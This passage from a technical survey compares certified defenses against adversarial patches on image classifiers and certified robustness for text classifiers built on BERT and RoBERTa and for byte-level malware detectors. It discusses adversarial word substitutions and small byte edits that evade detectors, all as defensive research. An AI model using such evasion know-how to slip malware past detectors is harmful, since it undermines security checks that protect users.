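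Xiang and colleagues also describe a faster second round that gives the same certificate. It picks two masks that gave different labels, applies both at once, and discards one of them depending on the resulting label. A mask that covers the patch is never discarded, because the patch is still covered when a second mask is added. Each comparison eliminates one mask, so a prediction takes at most 36 + 35 = 71 passes. Clean accuracy is slightly lower because a wrong label has to pass fewer tests.

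Images of small objects are the hardest to certify, since two masks can hide the object completely. Certified accuracy by class ranged from 100% for hamsters to 4% for Appenzeller dogs.

### Training on the masks that cause errors

An image is certified only if the network classifies all 666 masked versions of it correctly. PatchCleanser can use a network that was not trained on masked pictures, but Xiang and colleagues normally fine-tuned theirs with Cutout, which hides two randomly placed 128 × 128 squares in each training image. On ImageNet, this raised the ResNet's certified accuracy from 41.6% to 53.0%. The transformer, which already handled missing content better, improved only from 59.4% to 62.1%.

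Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, noticed that networks trained this way still misclassified some two-mask pictures in which the object was clearly recognizable. They proposed training on the pair of masks that gives the highest loss. Finding that pair exactly would take 666 passes per training image, so their method, Greedy Cutout, first finds the single mask that gives the highest loss and then the second mask that gives the highest loss when combined with the first. This takes 71 passes.

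A faster version first tries nine large masks, then only the four smaller masks that together cover the worst of the nine. It runs this search once for each of the two masks, which takes 26 passes in total. With a ResNet certified using nine masks, it reached 51.2% certified accuracy against 3% patches, compared with 51.6% for an exhaustive search.

How the masks were chosen mattered more than their size and shape. Against 3% patches, with 36 masks and a ResNet, Cutout gave 50.9% certified accuracy, and random masks from the certification set gave 50.3%. Hiding the area most important to the network's decision, as estimated by a standard visualization method, gave 51.1%. Greedy Cutout gave 56.6%.

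For the transformer, the gain depended on the patch size:

| ImageNet, ViT-B/16, 36 masks | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout, clean | 83.4% | 83.2% | 83.1% |
| Cutout, certified | 65.2% | 61.2% | 58.1% |
| Greedy Cutout, clean | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Greedy Cutout, certified | 65.6% | 63.1% | 62.3% |

For 2% patches, Greedy Cutout's certified accuracy was 1.9 points higher than that of Saha and colleagues' Cutout baseline, but only one point higher than Xiang and colleagues had reported. The gain may be largest at 3% because the training masks the paper describes are the right size for 3% patches. *CertMask* lists Greedy Cutout at 82.4% clean and 64.9% certified accuracy for 2% patches, both higher than the original results.

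### Detecting an attack with one round

Certified detection needs only one round of masking, as in ScaleCert. If the network labels the clean image correctly under each mask on its own, any successful attack will make its predictions disagree.

*PatchCensor* applies this idea inside a vision transformer. It masks attention rather than pixels, so the other tokens get no information from the hidden ones. With 16-pixel tokens, a 32-pixel patch can touch at most three tokens in each direction. The defense therefore hides a 3 × 3 window of tokens and moves it one token at a time over the 14 × 14 grid, which gives 12 × 12 = 144 positions. It returns the label predicted from the complete image and raises an alarm unless all 144 masked predictions agree with it.

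This requires no additional training. On ImageNet, the paper's abstract reports certified detection of 2% patches for 67.1% of images, while its results table reports 69.4%. A ResNet-50 with masks in the same positions certified 56.3%.

The clean accuracy of 81.8% includes correctly labeled images that raise a false alarm. An image counts as certified if its label is correct and all the masked answers agree, so the difference between clean and certified accuracy is the share of clean images that get both a correct label and a false alarm. This is 12% or 15% of all images, depending on which certified figure is right.

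False alarms also affect the comparison with PatchCleanser. Xiang and colleagues ran an older detection defense, Minority Reports, with their own transformer and masks. It certified up to 74.3% of images against patches covering 2% of the image, but only about 60% when they adjusted it to keep clean accuracy near 84%. PatchCleanser nearly matches the adjusted version in both certified and clean accuracy, and it always returns a label.

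*PatchCensor* also gives some evidence that hiding a small area works better than voting over narrow strips when the object is small. In one experiment, the team shrank CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels to 20 and filled the space around them. The share of images certified against 5 × 5 patches fell from 88.9% to 66.6% for PatchCensor and from 51.9% to 1.0% for column smoothing. PatchCensor's figures are for detection and column smoothing's are for recovery, so how far each method fell is more informative than the gap between them. Most columns of the shrunken pictures contain little or none of the object, which leaves column smoothing with a much smaller vote margin.

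### Whether CertMask's figure is a recovery certificate

CertMask, published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, is designed to recover the correct label with only one round of masks. It places the masks so that each possible patch lies completely inside at least k of them. A mask M pixels wide covers a patch p pixels wide when the patch's center falls within the mask's central interval of length M − p. The masks provide k-fold coverage if these intervals, or the corresponding rectangles in two dimensions, cover every point at least k times.

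For a 32-pixel patch, the paper uses 48-pixel masks and k = 3 × 2 = 6. The interval is 16 pixels long, so the masks start 16/3 pixels apart horizontally and 16/2 = 8 pixels apart vertically. The paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. If all the answers are the same, CertMask returns that label. If they differ and one label appears exactly k times, it returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the most common label.

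The paper's four theorems concern when a mask covers a patch and how many masks are needed. None of them proves that the rule for combining the answers returns the correct label, and coverage alone cannot guarantee that it does. Suppose the network labels a picture of a dog correctly under every mask. An attacker then adds a patch, which six masks cover completely. If the other 1,170 answers all change to "cat", then "dog" appears exactly six times and CertMask returns "dog". But if one of those 1,170 answers remains "dog", then "dog" appears seven times, no label appears exactly six times, and CertMask returns "cat".

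The attacker may not have to plan for this. Neighboring masks are only a few pixels apart, so some of them leave only a thin strip of the patch visible, and the network may well still recognize the dog. For the rule to work, we would also have to assume that the patch changes the answer whenever any part of it is visible, and that no wrong label also appears exactly six times.

*CertMask* reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for 2% patches, and presents the certified figure as 13.4 points better than PatchCleanser's. It defines certified accuracy as the share of images that pass its certification procedure but does not describe the procedure. The figure may be the share of images that the network labels correctly under each mask applied on its own. That condition proves detection, and 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues got for detection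 with the same type of transformer.

Other results in the paper fit this explanation. Against 3% patches, certified accuracy fell from 78.6% with one-fold coverage to 74.0% with six-fold coverage, as expected if each additional mask adds another chance for an error. When the team repeated the same masks six times instead of shifting them, accuracy stayed at 78.6%. One result is hard to explain under any interpretation. Certified accuracy was about 66.8% against patches 130 pixels wide, but only about 62% with 120-pixel masks, which are too small to cover such a patch.

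CertMask's 75.5% therefore should not rank above PatchCleanser's 62.1% as a recovery result. It is also doubtful that CertMask saves computation at this setting, as claimed, because 1,176 passes are more than PatchCleanser needs in its worst case.

### The patch size has to be known in advance

A masking defense must build its masks for a maximum patch size, whereas column smoothing uses the same votes for any patch size. The masking proof fails if a patch is larger than the masks are built to cover. In the example with 64-pixel masks, a 33-pixel patch that starts at pixel 32 extends one pixel beyond the first mask and begins one pixel before the second. If no mask covers the whole patch, the attacker may be able to make all 36 answers give the same wrong label.

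Setting a higher limit on patch size reduces certified accuracy much more than clean accuracy. When Xiang and colleagues built the 36 masks for 64 × 64 patches, PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of ImageNet images. With masks for 112 × 112 patches, which cover a quarter of the image, it certified 20.5%, while clean accuracy stayed above 80%.

The defender can also add masks for patches of other shapes. Every rectangular patch that covers up to 1% of the image fits inside one of six rectangles, which range from 5 × 224 to 224 × 5 pixels. With masks for all six, PatchCleanser certified 49.8% of 500 test images, compared with 68.2% for square patches alone. To handle two patches at once, the defender replaces each mask with a pair of masks, and the classifier must be correct under every combination of four masks for an image to be certified. PatchCleanser certified 45.8% of the 500 images against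 two 1% patches, compared with 63.2% against one 2% patch.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, tried to estimate the patch size from the attacked image. Their defense starts with masks that cover at least a quarter of the image and runs a version of PatchCleanser's two-round test. If the prediction under some mask stays the same whichever second mask is added, the defense treats the masks as still larger than the patch and repeats the test with smaller ones. When no mask passes, it uses the previous mask size as the estimated patch size in an existing defense such as PatchCleanser.

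The estimates were too large on average, which reduced certified accuracy. On ImageNet, the defense estimated 30-pixel patches at 51 pixels, and PatchCleanser's certified accuracy fell from 57.9% with the true size to 53.3% with the estimate. For 50-pixel patches, the estimate was 85 pixels, and certified accuracy fell from 53.2% to 31.9%.

The proof behind the estimate assumes that the patch covers no more than a quarter of the image and that the network gives a wrong answer whenever any pixel of the patch is visible. Yang and colleagues built the second assumption into their tests, but a real attacker doesn't have to satisfy it. If the outer pixels of a patch are harmless on their own, a mask that covers only its center can pass the test. The defense then underestimates the patch's size, and the masks it builds may be too small for PatchCleanser's proof to apply. A defender who assumes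 only the quarter-image limit can use PatchCleanser with masks for 112 × 112 patches. This certifies fewer images but requires no assumption about how a partly visible patch affects the network.

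## Choosing among certified patch defenses

No certified patch defense has the highest clean accuracy, certified accuracy and speed at once. Masking is the most accurate approach, but its best version processes about two images a second on a workstation GPU. Networks with small receptive fields run almost as fast as undefended ones but have certified far fewer images. PatchCURE (Xiang et al., USENIX Security 2024) combines these two designs in one network and lets the defender choose the balance between accuracy and speed.

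### The approaches side by side

The table covers one 32 × 32 patch anywhere on a 224 × 224 ImageNet image. All the speeds come from the PatchCURE experiments on an RTX A4000 GPU, where an undefended ViT-B processed 191.7 images a second with 83.7% accuracy.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second | What must be known about the patch | Retraining | Source and hardware |
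|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column smoothing, ViT-B, most accurate setting | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 | Nothing | Yes | Xiang and colleagues, A4000 |
| Column smoothing, ViT-B, fast setting | 67.3% | 33.0% | 20.5 | Nothing | Yes | Xiang and colleagues, A4000 |
| Column smoothing, ViP | 75.8% | 40.4% | 0.8 | Nothing | Yes | Accuracy: Li and colleagues. Speed: Xiang and colleagues, A4000 |
| Column smoothing, ECViT | 78.6% | 41.7% | 2.3 | Nothing | Yes | Accuracy: Chen and colleagues. Speed: Xiang and colleagues, A4000 |
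| Small receptive field, Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 181.5 | Nothing | Yes | Xiang and colleagues, A4000 |
| Small receptive field, PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 | Largest size and shape | Yes | Xiang and colleagues, A4000 |
| Masking, PatchCleanser, most accurate setting | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 | Largest size and shape | Optional | Xiang and colleagues, A4000 |
| Masking, PatchCleanser, fast setting | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 | Largest size and shape | Optional | Xiang and colleagues, A4000 |
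| Masking, CertMask | 84.5% | | | Largest size | Optional | *CertMask*, no speed measured |
| PatchCURE, fastest setting | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 | Largest size and shape | Yes | Xiang and colleagues, A4000 |

"Nothing" means that the defense doesn't need a patch size to make predictions, but the defender still has to choose one to calculate a certificate. CertMask's certified accuracy is missing because its published figure of 75.5% is probably not a recovery result.

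### How PatchCURE splits the network

PatchCURE divides an ordinary network, such as a 12-layer ViT-B, after layer k:

1. The first k layers process the whole picture once. Each token can exchange information only with the other tokens in its group, so a patch affects only the groups it touches.
2. The defense masks part of the resulting features and runs the remaining layers, which have a full view of everything left unmasked. It repeats this for every mask position.
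3. It combines the answers with PatchCleanser's two-round rule, applying the masks to the features instead of the picture.

PatchCleanser repeats the whole network for every mask, while PatchCURE repeats only the layers after the split.

Xiang and colleagues tried three kinds of group. In each direction, a patch can touch ⌈(m + r − 1)/s⌉ groups, where m is the patch size, r the group's size in pixels and s the spacing between groups. The formula is the same as for BagNet. The other columns are calculated from this number, for masks that move one group at a time.

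| Tokens in a group (height × width) | Pixels covered | Groups a 32 × 32 patch can touch | Masks | Share of image that two masks can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 2 | 224 × 32 | 2 of 7 | 6 | 57% |
| 14 × 1 | 224 × 16 | 3 of 14 | 12 | 43% |
| 2 × 2 | 32 × 32 | 4 of 49 | 36 | 16% |

The groups in the first two rows are vertical bands, much like the ablations in column smoothing. But the bands don't overlap, so the network can process all of them in one pass.

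The proof uses the formula to limit which features a patch can change, so at least one mask covers all of them. It then applies PatchCleanser's proof, which works for features as well as for pixels. If the remaining layers return the correct label for the clean image under every pair of masks, no patch of the stated size can change the predicted label.

PatchCleanser is the special case k = 0, where the full-view part is the entire network and the masks cover the picture itself. With 2 × 2 groups, PatchCURE uses 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels, as PatchCleanser does by default. In this setting PatchCURE certified 61.6% of images, compared with 61.1% for PatchCleanser in the same experiments. At the other extreme, k = 12, all the attention layers have a restricted view. Only an averaging step and a linear classifier have to be repeated, which takes almost no time.

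### Moving the split

The next table shows some of the settings for ViT-B. Latency is the time for a single image, again on an A4000.

| Group | Layers with a restricted view (k) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 2 | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 | 10.3 ms |
| 14 × 1 | 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 | 9.8 ms |
| 2 × 2 | 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 | 9.7 ms |
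| 14 × 2 | 11 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 | 13.8 ms |
| 14 × 2 | 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 | 21.1 ms |
| 14 × 2 | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 | 32.4 ms |
| 14 × 2 | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 | 54.3 ms |
| 14 × 1 | 0 | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 | 117.2 ms |
| 2 × 2 | 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 | 433.3 ms |

With 14 × 2 groups, moving the split from layer 12 to layer 6 raises clean accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy by 3.3, but makes the defense about five and a half times slower. Moving it from layer 6 to layer 0 adds less than half a point to either accuracy.

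The last three rows have almost the same clean accuracy, but their certified accuracy differs by up to 13.8 points. None of these settings has restricted layers, so the difference must come from the masks. Two masks can hide 57% of the picture with 14 × 2 groups but only 16% with 2 × 2 groups. A defender who can tolerate a slow defense should therefore use smaller groups as well as an earlier split.

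A larger network is another way to use extra computation. A 24-layer ViT-L with all its layers restricted reached 80.3% clean and 47.7% certified accuracy at 58.0 images a second. That is slightly better than ViT-B with k = 9 at the same speed, but it uses more than twice the memory.

### Where the 16 to 23 points come from

Xiang and colleagues report that PatchCURE's clean and certified accuracy are 16 to 23 points higher than those of earlier defenses that run at close to undefended speed. This claim is based on a comparison with PatchGuard, in which PatchCURE's three fastest transformer settings scored 16.7 to 23.7 points higher in clean accuracy and 18.2 to 21.1 points higher in certified accuracy.

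However, PatchGuard used a BagNet, while these PatchCURE settings used a vision transformer pretrained as a masked autoencoder (MAE). Xiang and colleagues also ran PatchGuard with PatchCURE's own networks:

| Group | PatchGuard, clean | PatchCURE, clean | PatchGuard, certified | PatchCURE, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 2 | 76.9% | 78.3% | 23.1% | 44.2% |
| 14 × 1 | 75.2% | 76.3% | 29.9% | 47.1% |
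| 2 × 2 | 69.6% | 71.3% | 33.0% | 46.8% |

PatchCURE's lead in clean accuracy shrinks to 1.1 to 1.7 points, so almost all of the original lead came from the network and its training. Its lead in certified accuracy is still 13.8 to 21.1 points. Most of that lead therefore comes from replacing PatchGuard's rule with two rounds of masking.

A defense's accuracy depends on how its network is trained, even when the architecture stays the same. Training BagNet-17 with a newer recipe raised PatchGuard's clean accuracy from 54.6% to 60.4%, but raised its certified accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points.

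### Other problems with the comparison

The column-smoothing rows also use different pretraining. The fairest comparison is with ViP, which uses a ViT-B with MAE pretraining, as PatchCURE does. PatchCURE with 14 × 1 groups and k = 12 had 6.7 points higher certified accuracy than ViP and almost the same clean accuracy. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues compared a voting defense with PatchCURE, using the same kind of base network for both. The voting defense reached 71.4% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy, and PatchCURE reached 81.4% and 53.4%.

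The advantage doesn't extend to CIFAR-10, where the fastest PatchCURE setting certified 67.6% of images, the same as column smoothing with an ordinary ViT-B, while ECViT certified 76.4%. The PatchCURE test used slightly larger patches, about 4.6 pixels on the original images instead of 4. PatchCURE was also more than 80 times as fast as ECViT.

The speed of column smoothing depends heavily on the implementation. Salman and colleagues timed ViT-B with every tenth column at the equivalent of 325 images a second on an A100, about 30% of the undefended speed. The fast setting in the PatchCURE comparison reached only 11% of the undefended speed. The operation count for ViP equals 224 full passes of ViT-B, which suggests that the version counted didn't drop the blank tokens.

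This doesn't change the ranking. At 30% of the undefended speed, column smoothing would process about 58 images a second on the A4000, the same as PatchCURE with k = 9. Salman and colleagues report 68.3% clean and 36.9% certified accuracy for column smoothing at that setting, compared with 80.0% and 46.7% for PatchCURE.

Detection results can't be ranked against these figures. When Xiang and colleagues switched the fastest PatchCURE setting from recovery to detection, its certified accuracy rose from 44.2% to 64.7%. Its clean accuracy fell from 78.3% to 64.7% because they counted a false alarm on a clean image as an error. Papers that don't count false alarms this way report much higher clean accuracy. For example, ViP's detection defense has a clean accuracy of 83.66% in its own paper and 74.6% in the PatchCURE paper.

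Some defenses, such as PatchGuard, can be tuned to the patch size used in the test, while column smoothing uses one model for every size. PatchCURE also builds its masks for one patch size, and wide groups make it more sensitive to the size chosen. With 14 × 2 groups, a patch more than 33 pixels wide can touch three of the seven bands, so two masks can hide six.

Small differences between results from different test subsets mean little. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy ranged from 62.1% to 63.6% across its main ImageNet results and two smaller samples. With 500 images, the 95% margin of error for a figure near 62% is about four percentage points. The main PatchCleanser result also benefited from pretraining on additional images, and the PatchCURE comparison left out this pretraining.

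### Choosing for a tight time limit

On an A4000 GPU, PatchCleanser's fast setting takes 83 milliseconds per image and the fast column-smoothing setting takes 177, so both are too slow for a camera system that must classify each image within 15 milliseconds. PatchGuard with a BagNet takes 11.5 milliseconds but is much less accurate than PatchCURE.

Four of the PatchCURE settings in the table above fit the limit. Of these, the k = 11 setting has the highest clean accuracy (79.1%) and takes 13.8 milliseconds. However, Xiang and colleagues measured latency on clean images, and an attack can cause many more disagreements between masks. With six masks, the two rounds can require up to 21 different runs of the last layer instead of six. An attacker might therefore be able to push the defense past the time limit.

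With k = 12, those extra runs take almost no time. The best choice is then 14 × 1 groups if certified accuracy matters most, and 14 × 2 groups if clean accuracy does. For a system that has to withstand two 32 × 32 patches, one option is 2 × 2 groups with k = 12, which certified 34.9% of images at 164.6 images a second.

### Choosing when the patch size is uncertain

Suppose a sticker is usually about 32 pixels wide in the picture but could be as wide as 60, and speed is not a concern. PatchCleanser with masks for 32 × 32 patches has no guarantee against the larger sticker, while column smoothing's certified accuracy falls gradually as patches get larger. With ViT-B and 19-pixel columns, it falls from 43.8% against 23-pixel patches to 34.3% against 39-pixel ones.

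The defender can offset this apparent advantage of column smoothing by building PatchCleanser's masks for 64 × 64 patches. PatchCleanser then certifies 46.1% of images against every square patch up to that size, which is more than column smoothing certifies even against 23-pixel patches. Different pretraining may account for part of the lead at 23 pixels. Against a 60-pixel patch, column smoothing would need 191 of the 224 votes, and its certified accuracy would be below 34.3%.

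The defender should therefore choose masking with a generous size limit, even if they can safely assume only that the patch covers no more than a quarter of the image. PatchCleanser still certifies 20.5% of images in that case, while column smoothing with 19-pixel columns can't certify any images against a square patch more than 93 pixels wide.

### The case for column smoothing

Column smoothing still makes sense when the defender can't justify any limit on patch size, or wants to know how large a patch each prediction can withstand. For example, a vote margin of 120 with 19-pixel columns certifies the prediction against patches up to 41 pixels wide. PatchCleanser's test only shows whether a prediction is certified for the patch size its masks cover.

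The proof of a column certificate is simple because it only requires counting the columns a patch can touch. That count depends only on the patch's width, so a certificate for a 32 × 32 patch also holds if the attacker controls a full-height band 32 pixels wide, which is 14% of the image.

Column smoothing can also certify an image that someone has already attacked. If the vote on the received image has a wide enough margin, no patch could change the label, so the original image, which differs by at most one patch, must have the same label. In PatchCURE's certification test, by contrast, every masked prediction must match the unmasked one. If a patch has changed the unmasked prediction on an image that would otherwise pass, the prediction with the patch masked will differ from it, and the test will fail.

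Zhou and colleagues confirmed this on 500 ImageNet pictures attacked with 32 × 32 patches. PatchCURE returned the correct label for 62.2% of them but could not certify any. This matters if the system should act automatically only on certified predictions.

### The case against column smoothing

The ability to certify attacked images has limited use. An image is guaranteed a certificate after any attack only if its original margin exceeds 4Δ, because the attack can reduce the margin by 2Δ and certification requires more than 2Δ. With 19-pixel columns and a 32-pixel patch, the winning class needs 213 of 224 votes. The voting defense that Zhou and colleagues tested met this requirement for only 12.1% of images.

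Their own masking defense, MRCert, met it for 15.6%, by requiring the correct answer under every combination of four masks. Its clean accuracy was 81.3%, about ten points higher than the voting defense's. Certifying the 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one RTX 3090 GPU. The voting defense certified slightly more clean images against 32-pixel patches (41.2% versus 39.5%), but MRCert did better on both measures with 16-pixel patches.

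Column smoothing's other advantages are also limited. It doesn't need to know the patch's size to make a prediction, but it does rely on an assumption about shape, since wide, flat patches defeat it. Its proof is simple, but PatchCleanser's is also short, and the column formula for strided columns was still misprinted.

For most ImageNet-scale systems, if the defender can set a credible limit on patch size, PatchCURE is the better choice when predictions must be fast, and PatchCleanser is better otherwise. Column smoothing is worth its lower accuracy mainly when the defender needs to know the largest patch each prediction can withstand, or needs a certificate for images that may already contain a patch. Even in those cases, MRCert is a strong alternative if certifying against one patch size is enough and the defender has sufficient computing power.

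## Certifying text and byte sequences by masking or deleting elements

A sentence is a sequence of words, and a program file is a sequence of bytes. If an attacker only replaces elements, the sequence keeps its length and the proof for scattered pixels still works. But attackers can often insert or delete elements too, which shifts everything after the edit. A defense that compares the clean and attacked inputs position by position can't handle insertions or deletions.

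### Hiding random words

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies random ablation to text. Its method, RanMASK, hides a set percentage of the words in each copy of the text and takes a vote among a language model's answers. Zeng, Xu and colleagues used BERT and RoBERTa, which handle incomplete sentences well because they learn to fill in hidden words during pretraining.

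The pixel formula also gives Δ, the share of votes an attacker can affect by changing d words. But texts differ in length, so the defender has to calculate Δ for each text.

One of the paper's example sentences, "Season grades for every college football team this fall", has nine words. If each ablation keeps two words, 36 ablations are possible. An attacker who misspells "football" can affect the 8 that contain it, or 22.2%, so the label "sports" needs more than 72.2% of the votes. If the attacker also changes "grades" to "scores", 15 ablations contain a changed word, and the label needs more than 91.7%.

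The certificate covers any replacement, including misspellings, whereas earlier certified defenses for text, such as SAFER, covered only replacements from a known list of synonyms. This guarantee can be too broad, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) give the example of "He likes cat", which one change turns into either "He loves cat" or "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier with a certificate for one changed word must give both sentences the same label.

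### Why the factor β breaks the guarantee

Zeng and colleagues certify a label with vote share p if p − βΔ > 0.5, where β is the share of the affected ablations that voted for the label before the attack. Changing ablations that already voted for another label can't reduce this label's vote share, so the bound is correct if the defender knows β for the words the attacker changes.

The attacker chooses those words, so a certificate needs the largest β over all possible choices. The published algorithm uses p instead. Zeng and colleagues justify this by estimating β for randomly chosen sets of words, which gave almost exactly p. But the average of β over all sets of d words always equals p, because the same proportion of those sets affects each ablation. Their estimates therefore give no information about the worst set.

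Suppose a film review has ten words, one of them "wonderful", and each ablation keeps four. The 40% of ablations that contain "wonderful" all vote "positive", as do three quarters of the others, so p is 0.85. RanMASK calculates 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.51 and certifies the review against one changed word. If the attacker replaces "wonderful" and flips every vote that included it, "positive" falls to 45% and loses, so the certificate is false, and drawing more samples would not correct it.

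Setting β to 1 restores the guarantee. For a 43-word text with four words kept, a certificate against five changes then requires 90.2% of the votes instead of 83.6%. The defender could also estimate β for each possible set of five words, but a 43-word text has 962,598 such sets, and all the estimates would have to hold at once.

*MaskPure* (2024) uses the same approximation in its certificates. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a masking certificate that subtracts the full share of affected copies, as Levine and Feizi do for pixels.

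### Results on news and sentiment

The table shows results with RoBERTa on AG News (news items in four categories) and SST2 (sentences labeled by sentiment). The medians rely on the approximation for β, so they are estimates rather than guarantees and are probably somewhat too high.

| Words hidden | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, median certificate | SST2, clean accuracy | SST2, median certificate |
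|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 word | 91.2% | 1 word |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 words | 83.3% | 2 words |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 words | 81.4% | 2 words |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 words | 49.6% | none |

A news item usually contains several words that indicate its topic, so the model can often identify the topic from a tenth of the text. But the sentiment of a sentence may depend on one word, which most ablations hide at a 90% masking rate.

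RanMASK also withstood actual attacks better than an undefended model. TextFooler, an attack that substitutes synonyms, reduced accuracy on AG News to 15.8% for undefended RoBERTa and 55.1% for RanMASK at a 90% masking rate. But part of such a gain can come from interfering with the attack algorithm. With 5% of the words hidden, accuracy under TextFooler was 68.6% when the classifier counted votes and 13.2% when it averaged the model's raw scores. Nearly unanimous votes barely change when the attacker changes one word, so the attack can't identify which words matter. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend testing defenses with averaged scores.

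*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) reports the same problem with a model trained on randomly masked text. The model seemed most robust with a single random copy and became more vulnerable as it averaged more copies. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) criticizes RanMASK for losing more accuracy than other defenses and for needing a carefully tuned masking rate.

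*RobustMask* (2025) also uses random masking to certify models that rank documents in search results, where an attacker might change a few words to move a page up the list.

### Deleting elements and closing the gaps

RanMASK can't certify against deleted words, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest handling inserted words by adding blank tokens to the clean text in the same places, but a defender certifying a clean text doesn't know where an attacker would insert words.

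RS-Del deletes each element with probability q and closes the gaps, so the base classifier receives no information about the elements' original positions. It certifies robustness in *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into another.

The proof compares the clean sequence x with the attacked sequence x′ using their longest common subsequence, the longest list of elements that appear in both in the same order. Let μ be the winning label's share of the votes on x.

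1. Let a be the number of elements of x outside the common subsequence. An ablation of x deletes all of them with probability qᵃ.
2. The remaining ablations of x, a proportion 1 − qᵃ, keep at least one of those elements. Even if all of them vote for the winning label, it still gets at least μ − (1 − qᵃ) from ablations made up only of common elements.
3. Deleting elements from x′ can produce each of these common ablations too, and the base classifier gives it the same label. If x′ is b elements longer than x, the probability of each is multiplied by qᵇ, because b more elements have to be deleted. If x′ is shorter, b is negative.
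4. The label's share on x′ is therefore at least qᵇ(μ − 1 + qᵃ).

For example, an attacker might change "shares fell after weak results" to "shares really fell after weak". The common subsequence is "shares fell after weak", so a is 1, and b is 0 because the lengths are equal. If q is 0.8 and the correct label had 90% of the votes before the change, it keeps at least 0.9 − 1 + 0.8 = 0.7, or 70% of the votes.

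A certificate has to cover every combination of r edits. The worst is r replacements, because each one removes an original element and adds a new one. The bound is then μ − 1 + qʳ. With two labels and an ordinary majority vote, the certified edit distance is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − μ) / log q⌋.

Suppose a malware detector deletes 99.5% of a file's bytes in each ablation, and 98% of the votes are for "malicious". The formula certifies up to 130 edits of any kind. The certificate covers 134 edits if the attacker can only insert bytes, in which case the bound is qʳμ, and 642 if the attacker can only delete them. Huang and colleagues' table of formulas counts edits from the attacked sequence back to the clean one, so its row for deletions applies to an attacker who inserts bytes.

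### RS-Del on malware

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del with MalConv, a convolutional network that classifies Windows programs from their raw bytes. On the Sleipnir2 dataset, MalConv was 98.9% accurate without a defense. The table's last column is calculated from the formula.

| Bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Median certificate | Largest possible certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
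| 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 22 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

The medians are almost as large as a unanimous vote allows, so a better base classifier would hardly increase them. A higher deletion rate would increase them, but clean accuracy falls steeply at deletion rates above 99.5%. On VTFeed, a second dataset, accuracy had already fallen from 98.9% to 86.9% at a 99% deletion rate.

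The defender can get larger certificates for malicious files by lowering the vote share needed to call a file malicious. This raised the median certificate for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy. Certificates for benign files become smaller, but attackers have little reason to make a benign program look malicious.

A certificate for 137 bytes covers only about 0.06% of a typical file, but it can still be useful against small edits. In Huang and colleagues' sample, 83% of the matches for a widely used set of malware-detection rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could evade most of those rules with a small edit. But many attacks on neural networks add thousands of bytes.

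*CERT-ED* (2024) applies random deletion to text. Edit distances aren't directly comparable with RanMASK's word counts, so the paper compares how many texts each certificate covers. Random deletion covered more than RanMASK on every dataset, by a wider margin for longer texts. *AdaptDel* (2025) lets the deletion rate vary between inputs. A rate of 99.5% leaves about 10,000 bytes of a 2 MB program but would usually leave nothing of a short sentence.

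### Letting sections of a program vote

If the attacker's bytes are contiguous, the defender can divide the file into windows, classify each one separately, and take a majority vote, much as in column smoothing. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) splits MalConv's 2 MB input into non-overlapping windows. If each window contains w bytes, an attacker who overwrites p adjacent bytes can affect at most Δ = ⌈p/w⌉ + 1 votes. The extra vote covers a change that starts partway through a window. Ties count as malicious, so a malicious file is certified if "malicious" leads by at least 2Δ votes.

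MalConv was 98.61% accurate without the defense. The certified figures below are for changes that affect at most two windows:

| Windows | Approximate window size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.18% | 12.20% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.79% | 40.85% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.30% | 49.17% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.24% | 53.97% |

The table's rows cover attacks of different sizes. A change that affects two windows can be up to 512 KB when the model uses four windows, but only about 85 KB when it uses 24. Saha and colleagues also give a range of 37% to 64% for a 200 KB change, but such a change can affect at least two windows in every model, so the figure can't exceed 54%, the table's maximum.

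File length probably explains much of the low certified accuracy. The method ignores windows that contain only padding, and a certificate requires at least four votes. With eight windows, a file must be longer than 768 KB to get four votes.

Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, use much smaller windows of 512 to 4,096 bytes. A 100 KB file then has up to 200 votes. With 512-byte windows, clean accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 97.0% for the undefended MalConv. The next table gives certified accuracy by the size of the attack relative to the original file:

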